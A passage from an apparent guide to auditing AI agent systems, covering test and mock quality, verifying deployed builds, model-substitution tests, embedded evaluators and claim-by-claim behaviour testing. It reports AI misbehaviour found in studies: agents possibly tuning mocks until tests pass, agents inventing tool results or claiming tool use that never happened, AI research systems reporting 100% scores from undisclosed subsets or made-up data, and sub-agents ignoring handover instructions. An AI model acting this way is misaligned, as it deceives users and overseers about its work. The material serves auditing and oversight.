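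Their example of the last task is a payment function that tries a card up to three times and should stop once the bank approves. The mock bank times out on the first request and approves the second, but a faulty version of the function sends a third request anyway. The correct and faulty versions both report a successful payment, so a test that checks only the final result misses the fault. A test that also checks that the bank received exactly two requests catches it. In an agent system, the same kind of check would show whether the harness emailed a report twice, or whether the critic received a blank page.

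The new tests often ran without errors but used different mocks from the originals. The clearest comparison is DeepSeek-v4-pro on the Python tasks. When the model worked alone, 86.5% of the test cases passed with its mocks. When it worked through mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that can run the tests and revise its work, 96% passed. But the mocks' prepared answers matched the originals less well, and F1 fell from 64% to 49%. Results on the Java tasks were mixed. Overall, the agents were no better than the models alone at preserving the tests' ability to catch faults like the third bank request.

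An agent that can see whether a test passes may adjust the mock until it does. Ning and colleagues don't establish that this caused the drop, and a mock that differs from the original can still be reasonable. Still, this possibility is a good reason for an auditor to compare the mock's responses with a few real ones from the component it replaces.

Judging by their text, assertions written by agents check for specific results about as often as those written by people. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares 179,732 test files written by agents with 24,941 written by people, mostly by analysing the text of the tests without running them. It classes an assertion as weak if it checks only that a value exists, and strong if it checks for a specific value, condition or error. It found that 85.4% of the agents' assertions and 88.1% of the people's were strong. The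 analysis couldn't classify 11.6% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.5% of the people's, so the agents' true share of strong assertions could be higher than the people's.

Agents tested a wider variety of unusual inputs, such as empty lists and zeros (0.62 against 0.32 on the researchers' measure). Their tests also contained more features that can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next, such as random numbers or fixed waiting times (0.41 per file against 0.30). The auditor should therefore run an agent-written suite several times rather than rely on a single pass.

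A strong assertion can still be irrelevant. The critic test above would count as strong because it checks for the specific value "stopped".

### Tests generated from the code

If an agent works out a test's expected result by reading the function being tested, the test will confirm what the code does, even if the documentation describes different behaviour.

A test can score perfectly on every measure in this section even when the function it tests doesn't do its job. For example, the stubbed version of check_report returns "approved" for any report without checking it. An agent asked to write a test for it could read the code, pass in a sample report and assert that the answer is "approved". The test would pass and cover every line, and its assertion would be strong. Its mutation score would be 100%, since any change to the returned word would make it fail.

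The same problem affects tests that an agent writes for its own repairs. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examines a set-up in which the default prompt only recommends testing edge cases to make sure the fix is robust. The model decides whether, when and how to test. If it misunderstands the task, its code and tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding.

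HarnessTester also works from the code, yet it found real bugs because one part of a program often shows what another part should do. In Browser Use, the code for redacting secrets made its purpose clear enough for a test to expose a case the code missed. This approach can find contradictions within the code, but it wouldn't reveal that the code lacks a critic described in the README, which is why CASCADE writes its tests from the documentation instead.

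The auditor can use the repository's history to judge where a test came from. Coding agents often sign their commits as author or co-author, and Hora and Robbes found that all 500 of the signed commits they inspected had been correctly identified as agent commits. Developers can remove these signatures, so an unsigned commit may still be an agent's work. If one signed commit added both a function and its test, the auditor should suspect that the expected result came from the code. For a claim near the top of the list, the auditor can write down the expected result from the claim's original wording, without looking at the test, and then compare the two. For check_report, the expected result for a report with a false citation would be "reject", and the stubbed function would fail that check.

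## Checking that the audited code is the system people use

Trace links and test results describe one saved copy of the code, but users may be getting something else, such as an older build, a different prompt or a cheaper model. The auditor recorded a version when starting the claim list and now has to find out whether that version is the one people use.

Checking that the audited code is the system people use is fairly easy if users install the software themselves, because the auditor can download the same package and compare its files with the repository. It is harder for a hosted service, which runs on machines that usually only its operator can inspect.

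### What can differ, and how to check it

| What can differ | Example from the invented report system | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The server still runs last month's code | Compare the hash of the deployed package with the hash of a fresh build from the recorded commit |
| Settings | "Review" is off in the repository but on in the service | Export the settings from the running process, not from the repository's example file |
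| Feature flags (switches that operators can change without a new release) | One customer in ten gets a new writer agent | Get the flag values for an ordinary customer's account |
| Prompts fetched at run time | The harness downloads the critic's prompt from a database | Capture the text that the harness sends to the model |
| Tool servers run by others | The search provider starts storing queries | Save the tool list in each session and compare it with the last one; ask the operator for its software version and data policy |
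| Hosted model | The name "latest" now points to a different model | Request a dated version by name, log the identifier in each reply and test the interface statistically |
| Human workers | People write some of the reports | Compare the number of finished reports with model calls and staff records |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Different files almost never share a hash, so matching hashes show that two packages are identical.

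These differences can also work in the system's favour. Row 6 (an agent checks each report) fails with the default settings, but it may hold on the hosted service if the operator has turned "review" on. The auditor should then give two verdicts, one for each configuration. Feature flags can also mean that two customers of the hosted service get different agents on the same day. A developer's test account may have features that nobody else has yet, so it doesn't reliably show what customers get.

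For a quick test that needs no special access, the auditor can pick a visible change in the recorded commit, such as a reworded error message, and check whether it appears on the live service. If the old wording appears, the service is running different code from the recorded commit. The new wording is weaker evidence of a match, since other versions could include the same change.

Tool servers are the hardest to check because their operators can change the code without updating the description. Even a careful comparison of the two therefore applies only to the version examined. If the auditor can't see the server's code, the claim that files never reach third parties (row 10) stays undecided for that route.

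### Test environments that were connected to the internet

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests how well they can break into computers by giving them practice targets in environments meant to be closed. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the environments. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in late July. Models had been able to reach real systems for months by then, since the earliest of the four cases Anthropic had disclosed by September dates from January.

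Anthropic's July review also missed some runs. It covered about 141,000 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have had internet access. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found another set of runs with access. They then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public web addresses, and found no further cases as serious as the four.

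The July report acknowledges that checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

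Auditors can apply the same distinction to any system prompt. A line such as "You do not have internet access" describes the configuration, so it belongs on the claim list. The auditor checks it by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, directly, through the package installer and through any proxy. Any successful connection refutes the claim, but a failed attempt rules out only the route tried.

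### Purchases allegedly made by people

Nate was a shopping app that, according to Gizmodo, promised one-click purchases on any website "without human intervention". In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The indictment accuses him of raising more than $40 million by making false statements about the company's AI (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The US Securities and Exchange Commission filed a parallel action (Leiva, 2025).

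The prosecutors allege that contractors completed the purchases by hand and that the real automation rate was effectively zero. Morris (2025) places the workers in the Philippines and Romania. These were allegations in 2025, not court findings.

Reading the code would not settle a case like this, because a company can own a working checkout program and still have people place the orders. The claim is about a proportion:

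automation rate = purchases completed with no human step ÷ all completed purchases.

To measure how much of the work is done by people, the auditor needs a record of who or what completed each order. The auditor can compare those records with the payroll and with bills for model use, which the developer can't easily alter. Someone without access to the records can place orders at three in the morning, or fifty at once, and time them. Long delays would suggest that people are involved, but fast results wouldn't rule it out, since a large call centre can work through the night.

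### Tying a running system to its source code

Three techniques can replace some of the trust that the auditor would otherwise place in the developer.

A reproducible build lets an auditor check a published program against its source code. The developer publishes the commit, the exact version of every library and build tool, and the build instructions. The auditor follows the instructions on a separate machine and compares the hash of the result with that of the published program. Small details such as an embedded date can make the hashes differ, so developers have to remove them first. A match shows that the published program came from that source, but not that the hosted service runs it. If both parties used the same compromised build tool, it would put the same hidden code into both copies and the hashes would still match.

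Signed provenance saves the auditor from repeating the build. A build service fetches the commit, builds the program and writes a statement containing the program's hash, the repository, the commit and the build instructions. It then signs the statement with a key that the developer doesn't hold. The auditor verifies the signature, checks that the commit is the audited one and compares the hash with that of the supposedly deployed package. This works only if the build service is honest and secure. The auditor also can't confirm that the operator deployed the package without getting the hash from the live machine.

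Hardware attestation covers the running program. It needs a processor with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The check has five steps:

1. The auditor works out the expected hash of the software, ideally from a reproducible build.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads into the protected area.
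3. The auditor sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old answer.
4. The processor returns a signed report with the hash, the random number and an encryption key that belongs to the protected program.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hashes and uses the encryption key for the rest of the session, so that no other program can answer in its place.

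*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using this hardware for safety benchmarks. Users could verify the results while the developer's model and the auditor's test data stay confidential. The paper acknowledges that the method still depends on the hardware provider. Attackers have also broken this kind of protection. BadRAM, an attack the paper cites, does so by making two memory addresses refer to the same place.

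Even if the hardware is sound, the attestation report identifies only the software on one machine, and the operator could send other customers to a different one. If the harness downloads its prompts after it starts, the hash covers the downloading code but not the prompts. If the harness calls another company's model, that company would have to attest its own machines too.

These checks don't show that the software does what its README claims. For example, a faithfully built and attested copy of the stubbed critic would still approve every report.

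### Whether an interface serves the model it names

The operator of an agent system may not know which model it is using. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes "model substitution", in which a provider secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises and bills for, possibly to save money. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because a system prompt can set its answer.

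Auditors instead compare answers statistically. They send the same prompts many times to the interface under audit and to a reference, meaning a copy of the named model that they have good reason to trust. Suppose the prompt asks for a random number from 1 to 10, and the reference answers "7" 60% of the time while a cheaper model does so 40% of the time. The number of queries needed on each side is roughly

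n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two shares. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider and a 10% chance of missing a full substitution. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, n is about 126, which costs almost nothing with such short answers.

If the provider diverts only one query in ten to the cheaper model, the share of sevens falls from 60% to 58%, and n rises to about 12,700. Cutting the diverted share to a tenth thus multiplies n by about a hundred. Combining many prompts that separate the models well lowers n for both full and partial substitution, but partial substitution remains much harder to detect.

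*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds such a test for relays, services that resell access to other companies' models. It takes a reference "fingerprint" of each of 16 models from ten families, then tests interfaces that serve the named model and others that serve a different one. It also tries to identify the substitute model and estimate the share of queries the relay diverts.

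A provider can fail a test without committing fraud, because a changed setting or a hidden system prompt may also set it off. The relay paper counts an alarm as false only if the interface serves the named model under the reference configuration, so it doesn't count these alarms as false. False alarms also add up with repeated testing. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, will flag an honest provider about once every three weeks.

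A dishonest provider can also prepare for the test, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* analyses several ways to do this. The provider can serve a quantized copy of the model, with weights rounded to save memory, and the answers may hardly change. It can substitute another model for randomly chosen queries, recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, or withhold information such as the probabilities of individual words. The auditor should therefore mix test prompts with ordinary work and send them through the agent system's own account. A pass is evidence about the queries in the test, but only weak evidence about queries sent a month later.

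If the model's developer is also its only host, the auditor has no independent reference to compare it with. The auditor can still detect later changes by saving a set of answers on the audit date and repeating the prompts later, but this doesn't show whether the original model was the one named.

### What each level of access can confirm

| Access | What the auditor can confirm | What stays open |
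|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the system performed on the auditor's tasks; some signs of substitution | How many agents it has; where files go inside the service |
| Source code | Which components and mechanisms that version contains | Whether that version runs, and with which settings, prompts and model |
| A running instance with administrator rights | The settings in force, the prompts sent and the network traffic | Whether customers get the same configuration |
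| Staff embedded at the developer | Live settings, release records and what employees know about them | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |

Interviews and internal documents give an auditor less than direct access to the system would. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal materials and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Much of this is the developer's own account, so it would mostly count as further documentation on a claim list.

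Embedded assessors should be able to check more for themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

Outsiders still have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

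OpenAI announced narrower arrangements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement as offering source code, model checkpoints, monitoring systems and talks with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce states that this access is not comparable to employee-level access. It will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

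Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. An auditor could learn from such messages that a documented safeguard has been off for weeks. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to talk to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

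Few buyers of an agent system could place staff at the developer, but they can ask for an hour-long call in which an engineer shares a screen and opens the live settings. During the call, the auditor should choose what to open, starting with the settings relevant to the highest-ranked claims, and record anything the engineer declines to show.

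## Why agreement between documents, code and tests does not establish behaviour

Suppose an audit of the invented report system finds that the README describes an agent that checks each report, the code sends every report to this critic, the tests pass, and the operator has shown that this version is live. The critic may still approve reports full of false citations, and the audit would not reveal this because nobody has yet observed the critic checking reports.

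### The argument, step by step

1. What an agent system does in a run depends on the model, the harness, the prompts, the environment (the files, websites and services it works with) and the user's input.
2. The artefacts fix the harness and most of the text of the prompts. They usually name the model, but they don't show how it will respond, and they leave the environment and the input open.
3. A change in the model, the environment or the input can change what the system does.
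4. The same artefacts are therefore compatible with different behaviour, including behaviour that contradicts the documentation.

Written as a function, the behaviour is

B = f(M, H, P, E, X),

where M is the model, H the harness, P the prompts, E the environment and X the input. An artefact audit examines H and P. It can establish a claim about B only if the claim holds for every M, E and X that the system could meet. Even with all five fixed, B may vary between runs, because models usually choose their words partly at random.

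Even if M is an open-weight model, the auditor has to run it to find out whether it will reject a report with a false citation. The auditor can inspect the file and confirm that the right one is in place, but nobody can tell how the model will behave in this case from reading its billions of weights.

Small differences in a model's output can change the result. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in Gemini CLI that appeared when the model wrote a commit message containing backticks. The harness passed the message to the shell, which treated the text between the backticks as a command and dropped it from the message. A message without backticks would have gone through the same code unchanged.

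The argument rules out certainty, but agreement between the documents, code and tests could still make good behaviour likely. The likelihood depends on the kind of claim and has to be determined empirically.

### Claims that code and configuration can settle

The argument does not apply to code-enforced claims, because they hold whatever the model outputs. For example, CodeScribe's list of permitted shell programs applies regardless of the model's output or the user's request. The argument also does not apply to existence claims, because they are about the code and configuration themselves.

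This exception covers only what the code controls. Suppose a README claims that commands stop when they reach a time limit. The coding agent Codex had code to enforce such a limit, and in one case that Chen and colleagues describe, that code ended the main process. But the command had started a second process, which kept running and held the output channel open, so Codex continued to wait. An auditor who found the time limit in the code and marked the claim "code-enforced" would have been wrong, because the outcome also depended on what the command had started.

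### What contradictions in skills do when an agent runs

If the artefacts were a good guide to behaviour, contradictions between them should reliably cause trouble. Fan and colleagues tested this with skills.

The study covered 575 skills, 488 from GitHub and 87 from SkillBench, a benchmark whose skills were written and reviewed by people specifically for it. An automated checker flagged possible inconsistencies, and reviewers confirmed 1,182 of them. The checker looked for conflicts within a skill's documents, and between the documents and the code or the environment the skill needs. It mostly ignored undeclared behaviour. About two-thirds of the skills had at least one inconsistency, with similar rates for GitHub (67.4%) and SkillBench (64.4%).

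The researchers then built 49 tasks, each around one confirmed inconsistency in a GitHub skill. For each task, they wrote a realistic request whose most direct solution ran into the inconsistency, and a program that checked the result without using a language model. Three models attempted every task three times with the original skill, three times with a copy that fixed only that inconsistency, and three times with no skill. The score is the share of checks that the result passed.

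| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no skill | 0.534 | 0.498 | 0.689 |
| Score with the original skill | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.870 |
| Score with the repaired skill | 0.877 | 0.792 | 0.893 |
| Gain from the repair | 0.136 | 0.085 | 0.023 |
| Runs that followed the error into failure | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Runs that met the error and recovered | 27% | 22% | 56% |

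The agents read the skill in 97.1% of runs, so the models differed mainly in what they did after reading it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often started with the wrong approach and then corrected itself. Across the three models, recovering from an error took about 12 turns, or 28% of the run, so errors used up time even when the result was right.

Overclaims did the most harm. They accounted for 41 of the 97 runs in which an agent followed an error and failed, and Haiku failed this way on half of its runs with overclaims. When the documentation and the code both described a behaviour but disagreed about it, the agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs. Perhaps a conflict between two instructions is easier to notice than the absence of a promised feature.

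Fan and colleagues report that almost all the benefit of repair came from runs that had failed by following the error, which gained 0.366 on average. This is partly true by definition, because they placed a run in that group if a relevant check failed with the original skill and passed with the repaired one. Depending on the model, the repaired skill scored lower than the original on 6 to 14 of the 49 tasks, though with three attempts per task some of this is probably chance.

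The results show that the number of defects is a poor measure of harm at run time. Every task had exactly one defect, yet the harm ranged from none to the loss of more than a third of the score, depending on the type of defect and the model. An auditor therefore shouldn't rank two systems by their number of contradictions. Models also scored 0.18 to 0.21 points higher with a flawed skill than with none, which is more than any of them gained from the repair.

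Fan and colleagues did not vary the number of defects, so their study doesn't show whether a skill with ten defects does worse than a skill with one. They also designed the tasks to trigger the defects, so agents would presumably encounter them less often in ordinary use. They tested no frontier models. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, Qwen ran in a compressed version, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran without its reasoning mode. Stronger models would probably recover more often, but a trend across three models is weak evidence for that.

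### Failures with no contradiction to find

Every task in the skills study began with a contradiction, so the study can't show how often a system with consistent artefacts misbehaves. The models still failed 11% to 21% of the checks with the repaired skills. This is only weak evidence that such systems misbehave, because each repair removed just one inconsistency and others may have remained. Some runs also reached their token limit before finishing.

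Better evidence comes from faults that arise between components. Chen and colleagues studied "agent-reactive bugs", which appear only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. They started with 32,373 issue reports from Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. Filtering left 3,037 bug reports with enough discussion to analyse, and two researchers identified 255 agent-reactive bugs among them by hand.

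In 108 of the 255 cases, the agent gave a fluent answer and nothing signalled an error. One CrewAI user gave an agent a web search tool, and the agent returned text that looked like search results although the tool had never run. In another case, Codex described how it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. It had no permission to use those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. In the invented report system, row 3 is the claim that an agent researches each report by consulting sources. The search tool could be in the code, on the list that the harness sends to the model and covered by a passing test, but the claim would still be false if the agent never ran the tool.

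An instruction can also fail when one agent hands work to another. In one Codex case, the harness copied the main agent's conversation into a new sub-agent and added a message telling the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its own task. The sub-agent ignored this message, took the copied conversation as its instructions and tried to create further sub-agents. An auditor reading the code would have found the handover and the correct instruction.

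The same kind of model response can have different effects in different harnesses. When a model passed unexpected arguments to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI got stuck repeating itself in 13 of 29 cases, often because it returned the error to the model and let it try again. Tests of the model alone can't show whether a harness will crash or get stuck.

Some of these cases involve faulty artefacts. One CrewAI tool failed because its code assumed that an argument would always be present, a mistake that a careful reader could have found. Developers fixed 62 of the 255 bugs by changing the harness, most often where the model had supplied unexpected arguments. A check that rejects a bad argument before the tool runs makes part of the system's behaviour code-enforced. It is harder to fix ignored instructions this way. Of the 67 cases where the model ignored instructions,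 developers fixed 11 in the harness and attributed 22 to the model. One user complained that Codex had overwritten their edits without asking and suggested checking file versions first. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this, and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

The counts don't measure how often agents fail, because they come from bug reports that attracted discussion. Silent errors are probably under-represented, since a user has to notice one before reporting it.

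#### Teams that check less than a single agent

A team of agents can do worse than one agent alone even when each does its assigned job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to use 400 patient records to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task description set two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to decide which to favour.

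A single agent and a team of nine each attempted the task. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, and all nine ran the same model. The second task, with the same team structure, was to build a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation in the second.

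| Model | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

This is direct evidence that changing the model can change the behaviour of an otherwise identical system. An auditor who had tested the sepsis team with Sonnet 4.6 would have found almost no gap between the team and a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the same design performed far worse than a single agent, and an auditor could not have predicted this from that model's small gap on the recommender.

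Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each subtask before the coder could finish it. They tried separate reviewers, coders reviewing each other and reviews by the manager, each with ordinary and with safety-focused instructions. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap. A developer could truthfully write in such a team's README that a reviewer approves every subtask, and an auditor could confirm this from the code and run logs. A reader would probably infer that the reviews make the product safer, but these results don't support that.

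The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. With both measures, the sepsis teams scored about as well on safety as a single agent. The recommender teams scored within a few points of a single agent, except with Opus 4.6, where they were still eight points behind.

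Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The teams did these three things less often than the single agent. On the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers controlled for these behaviours. On the recommender task, it fell only from 12 to 10, so most of that gap has some other cause.

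Even the sepsis result doesn't prove the cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. The model that read the transcripts was also given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each positive label with a quotation. The study covers only Claude models. Because the two goals conflict, a low safety score reflects a different compromise rather than a broken program. The experiment shows that an auditor can't infer a team's behaviour from its members, its code and the presence of a review step, but it doesn't measure how often documentation is wrong.

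### When one misunderstanding produces all three

Agreement between documents, code and tests is most informative when the people who wrote them could have made different mistakes. If one developer or coding agent wrote all three, the same misunderstanding can appear in each.

Suppose a coding agent adds a citation checker to the invented report system and treats a citation as correct if its link opens. The agent writes in the README that the checker confirms every citation is correct. The code requests each web address and accepts the citation if the page loads, and the test uses one working link and one dead one. The test passes, and it would fail if someone broke the function. Yet the checker would accept a real page about gardening as the source for a claim about bicycle sales. An automated comparison of the README with the code would catch the problem only if the model doing the comparison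 used a different definition of "correct".

Some invented numbers show how little the extra agreement adds. Before looking at any tests, an auditor gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. A test passes 95% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, which raises the probability to about 83%. A pass on a second, independent test with the same rates would raise it to about 96%. But if the second test reflects the same misunderstanding as the first and passes whenever the first does, the probability stays at about 83%.

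Real cases usually fall in between, because even a confused author makes some separate mistakes that a comparison can catch. The coding agent that wrote the repository is a poor choice to audit it, because the agent may repeat its own misunderstanding. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, reviewers and coders also ran the same model, so shared blind spots may partly explain why the reviews helped so little, though the researchers didn't test this.

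### What artefacts can reveal

Reading the artefacts is still useful. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the final document. It used projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research and write papers about it.

The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked for one type of flaw at a time. Its input was either the paper alone or the paper with the run logs and the generated code. Each type of flaw had 200 projects, half of them with the flaw, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

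| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting misleading measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Running many experiments and reporting the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor in Luo and colleagues' study did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code helped with every flaw, but only the logs record behaviour. Because the study supplied both together, we can't tell how much of the 22.6-point gain came from each.

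The type of flaw gives some indication of whether the auditor relied on the code or the logs. To discover that a system ran ten experiments and reported only the best one, an auditor needs the record of the other nine. The code might show that the system could select results this way, but not which results it left out. A leak of test data is often visible in the code that divides the data, and accuracy rose most for that flaw. But the researchers had planted some of the flaws, including leaks, by editing the code and altering the logs to match, so the auditor could have used either to find a leak. Repeating the test with code only and with logs only would settle the question.

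The auditor also made many mistakes at 74% accuracy. It caught 78% of the flaws but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had the flaw, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags would be correct.

Still, code can expose a false result that looks convincing in a paper. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% of the test examples the wrong label, so a method tested on all of them could hardly score above 80%. Two runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100%. The system had used a smaller sample of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in one run, which the researchers discovered by reading the generated code.

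Reading code also helps with behaviour that rarely occurs. Suppose a tool uploads the user's file only when a request fails on the last day of the month. A thousand tests could run without triggering the upload, but an auditor who traces every network request in the code back to its conditions would find it.

Formal verification goes further, because a mathematical proof covers every input of a stated kind, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software with large numbers of generated inputs. One of the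 proved properties is that a single-threaded test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The bounds of such a proof matter to an auditor because a proof about inputs up to a set size doesn't cover longer ones, and a program free of memory errors can still give wrong answers. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model translate the Claude Agent SDK into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model of the code and its own specification. If an AI writes the specification from the same misunderstanding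 as the code, the software can be wrong even though the proof is valid.

For an agent system, a proof could show that no model output can start a shell command on a given route without approval. That would be excellent evidence for a claim that the code enforces approval on that route.

### Why artefacts refute better than they confirm

Most claims about behaviour require several conditions to hold at once, so a missing condition refutes a claim, but confirming one condition doesn't prove it. For the critic to stop bad reports, the harness has to call it, send it the right text and act on its answer, and the model has to recognise a bad report. If the code never calls the critic, the claim is false and no test run is needed. Even if the code does everything right, the claim is still unproven, because the model may not recognise a bad report.

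Refuting a claim from artefacts can also go wrong, because the auditor may have missed the relevant code or prompt. Even when a sentence in the documentation is false, the system may still complete the task. In the skills study, agents ran into the error and recovered in 155 of 441 runs. The claim list therefore needs separate entries for "false as written" and "the system fails at this task".

Prohibitions are an exception, because code can confirm them by blocking every route to the prohibited action. For other claims that depend on a model's response, agreement among the documents, code and tests justifies at most "no contradiction found, behaviour not tested".

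## Testing behaviour claim by claim

The auditor has to run the system to get beyond "no contradiction found, behaviour not tested". A general benchmark score is seldom enough to confirm or refute a claim, because it averages over many abilities and the claim concerns only one. The auditor therefore builds a small test for each claim that matters.

### From a claim to a test

The auditor should give the system tasks that a user who believed the claim would give it. If row 5 of the invented report system covers market summaries of under twenty pages, the auditor should request such summaries for markets that don't appear in the documentation, since the developers have probably tuned the system on their own examples.

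The auditor writes down the pass rule before the first run. The rule sets what counts as a pass, who decides, how many runs there will be, and which totals would confirm the claim, refute it or leave it open. It also covers awkward cases, such as a crash or an offline search provider. Without this rule, an auditor who has just read a nearly good report is likely to find reasons to pass it.

| Claim | Task | Pass rule for one run |
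|---|---|---|
| An agent researches each report by consulting sources | Summarise a market whose figures changed last month | The log contains a search, and the report's figures match a page that the search returned |
| The critic detects false citations | Check a draft with one planted false citation, or a sound draft | The critic objects to the planted citation, or approves the sound draft |
| 95% of citations are correct | Write a market summary | A person opens every cited page; the score is the share that support their sentences |

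All runs use the real model with the recorded prompts, tools and settings. Each starts from the same state, because notes saved in one run could change the next. The auditor keeps the complete run log, including the model's identifier and the number of tokens (word fragments) the model read and wrote. In *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, Li and Storhaug (2026) reviewed 18 recent papers. All named their models, but only a few gave the exact version. Li and Storhaug recommend publishing prompts, settings and run logs so that others can work out why a system succeeded.

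One run per task isn't enough. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on the same 500 programming tasks, ten times for each setting. The lowest and highest scores for each setting differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although nothing changed between runs. A temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, didn't remove the variation. A two-point improvement based on one run of each version may therefore be due to chance.

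### AgentTrust: comparing the reply with the tool log

AgentTrust, an open-source tool that Red Hat described in August 2026, automates part of this procedure for agents that publish an agent card. It generates three kinds of probe from the card. For a weather agent whose card lists "current weather conditions", an in-scope probe asks about the weather in Paris, and an out-of-scope probe asks the agent to schedule a meeting. A near-miss probe asks how much snow Boston got last winter, which uses weather vocabulary but requires historical data. Red Hat found that violations cluster around near misses.

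A language model rates each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance. If the tool log is available, AgentTrust compares it with the tools that the agent normally uses on in-scope probes. The log can lower the text score but never raise it. This reveals three patterns of violation:

| Pattern | The agent's reply | The tool log | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope leakage | Recommends hiking trails near Denver and adds the weather | A call to the declared weather tool | Halves the score for that probe |
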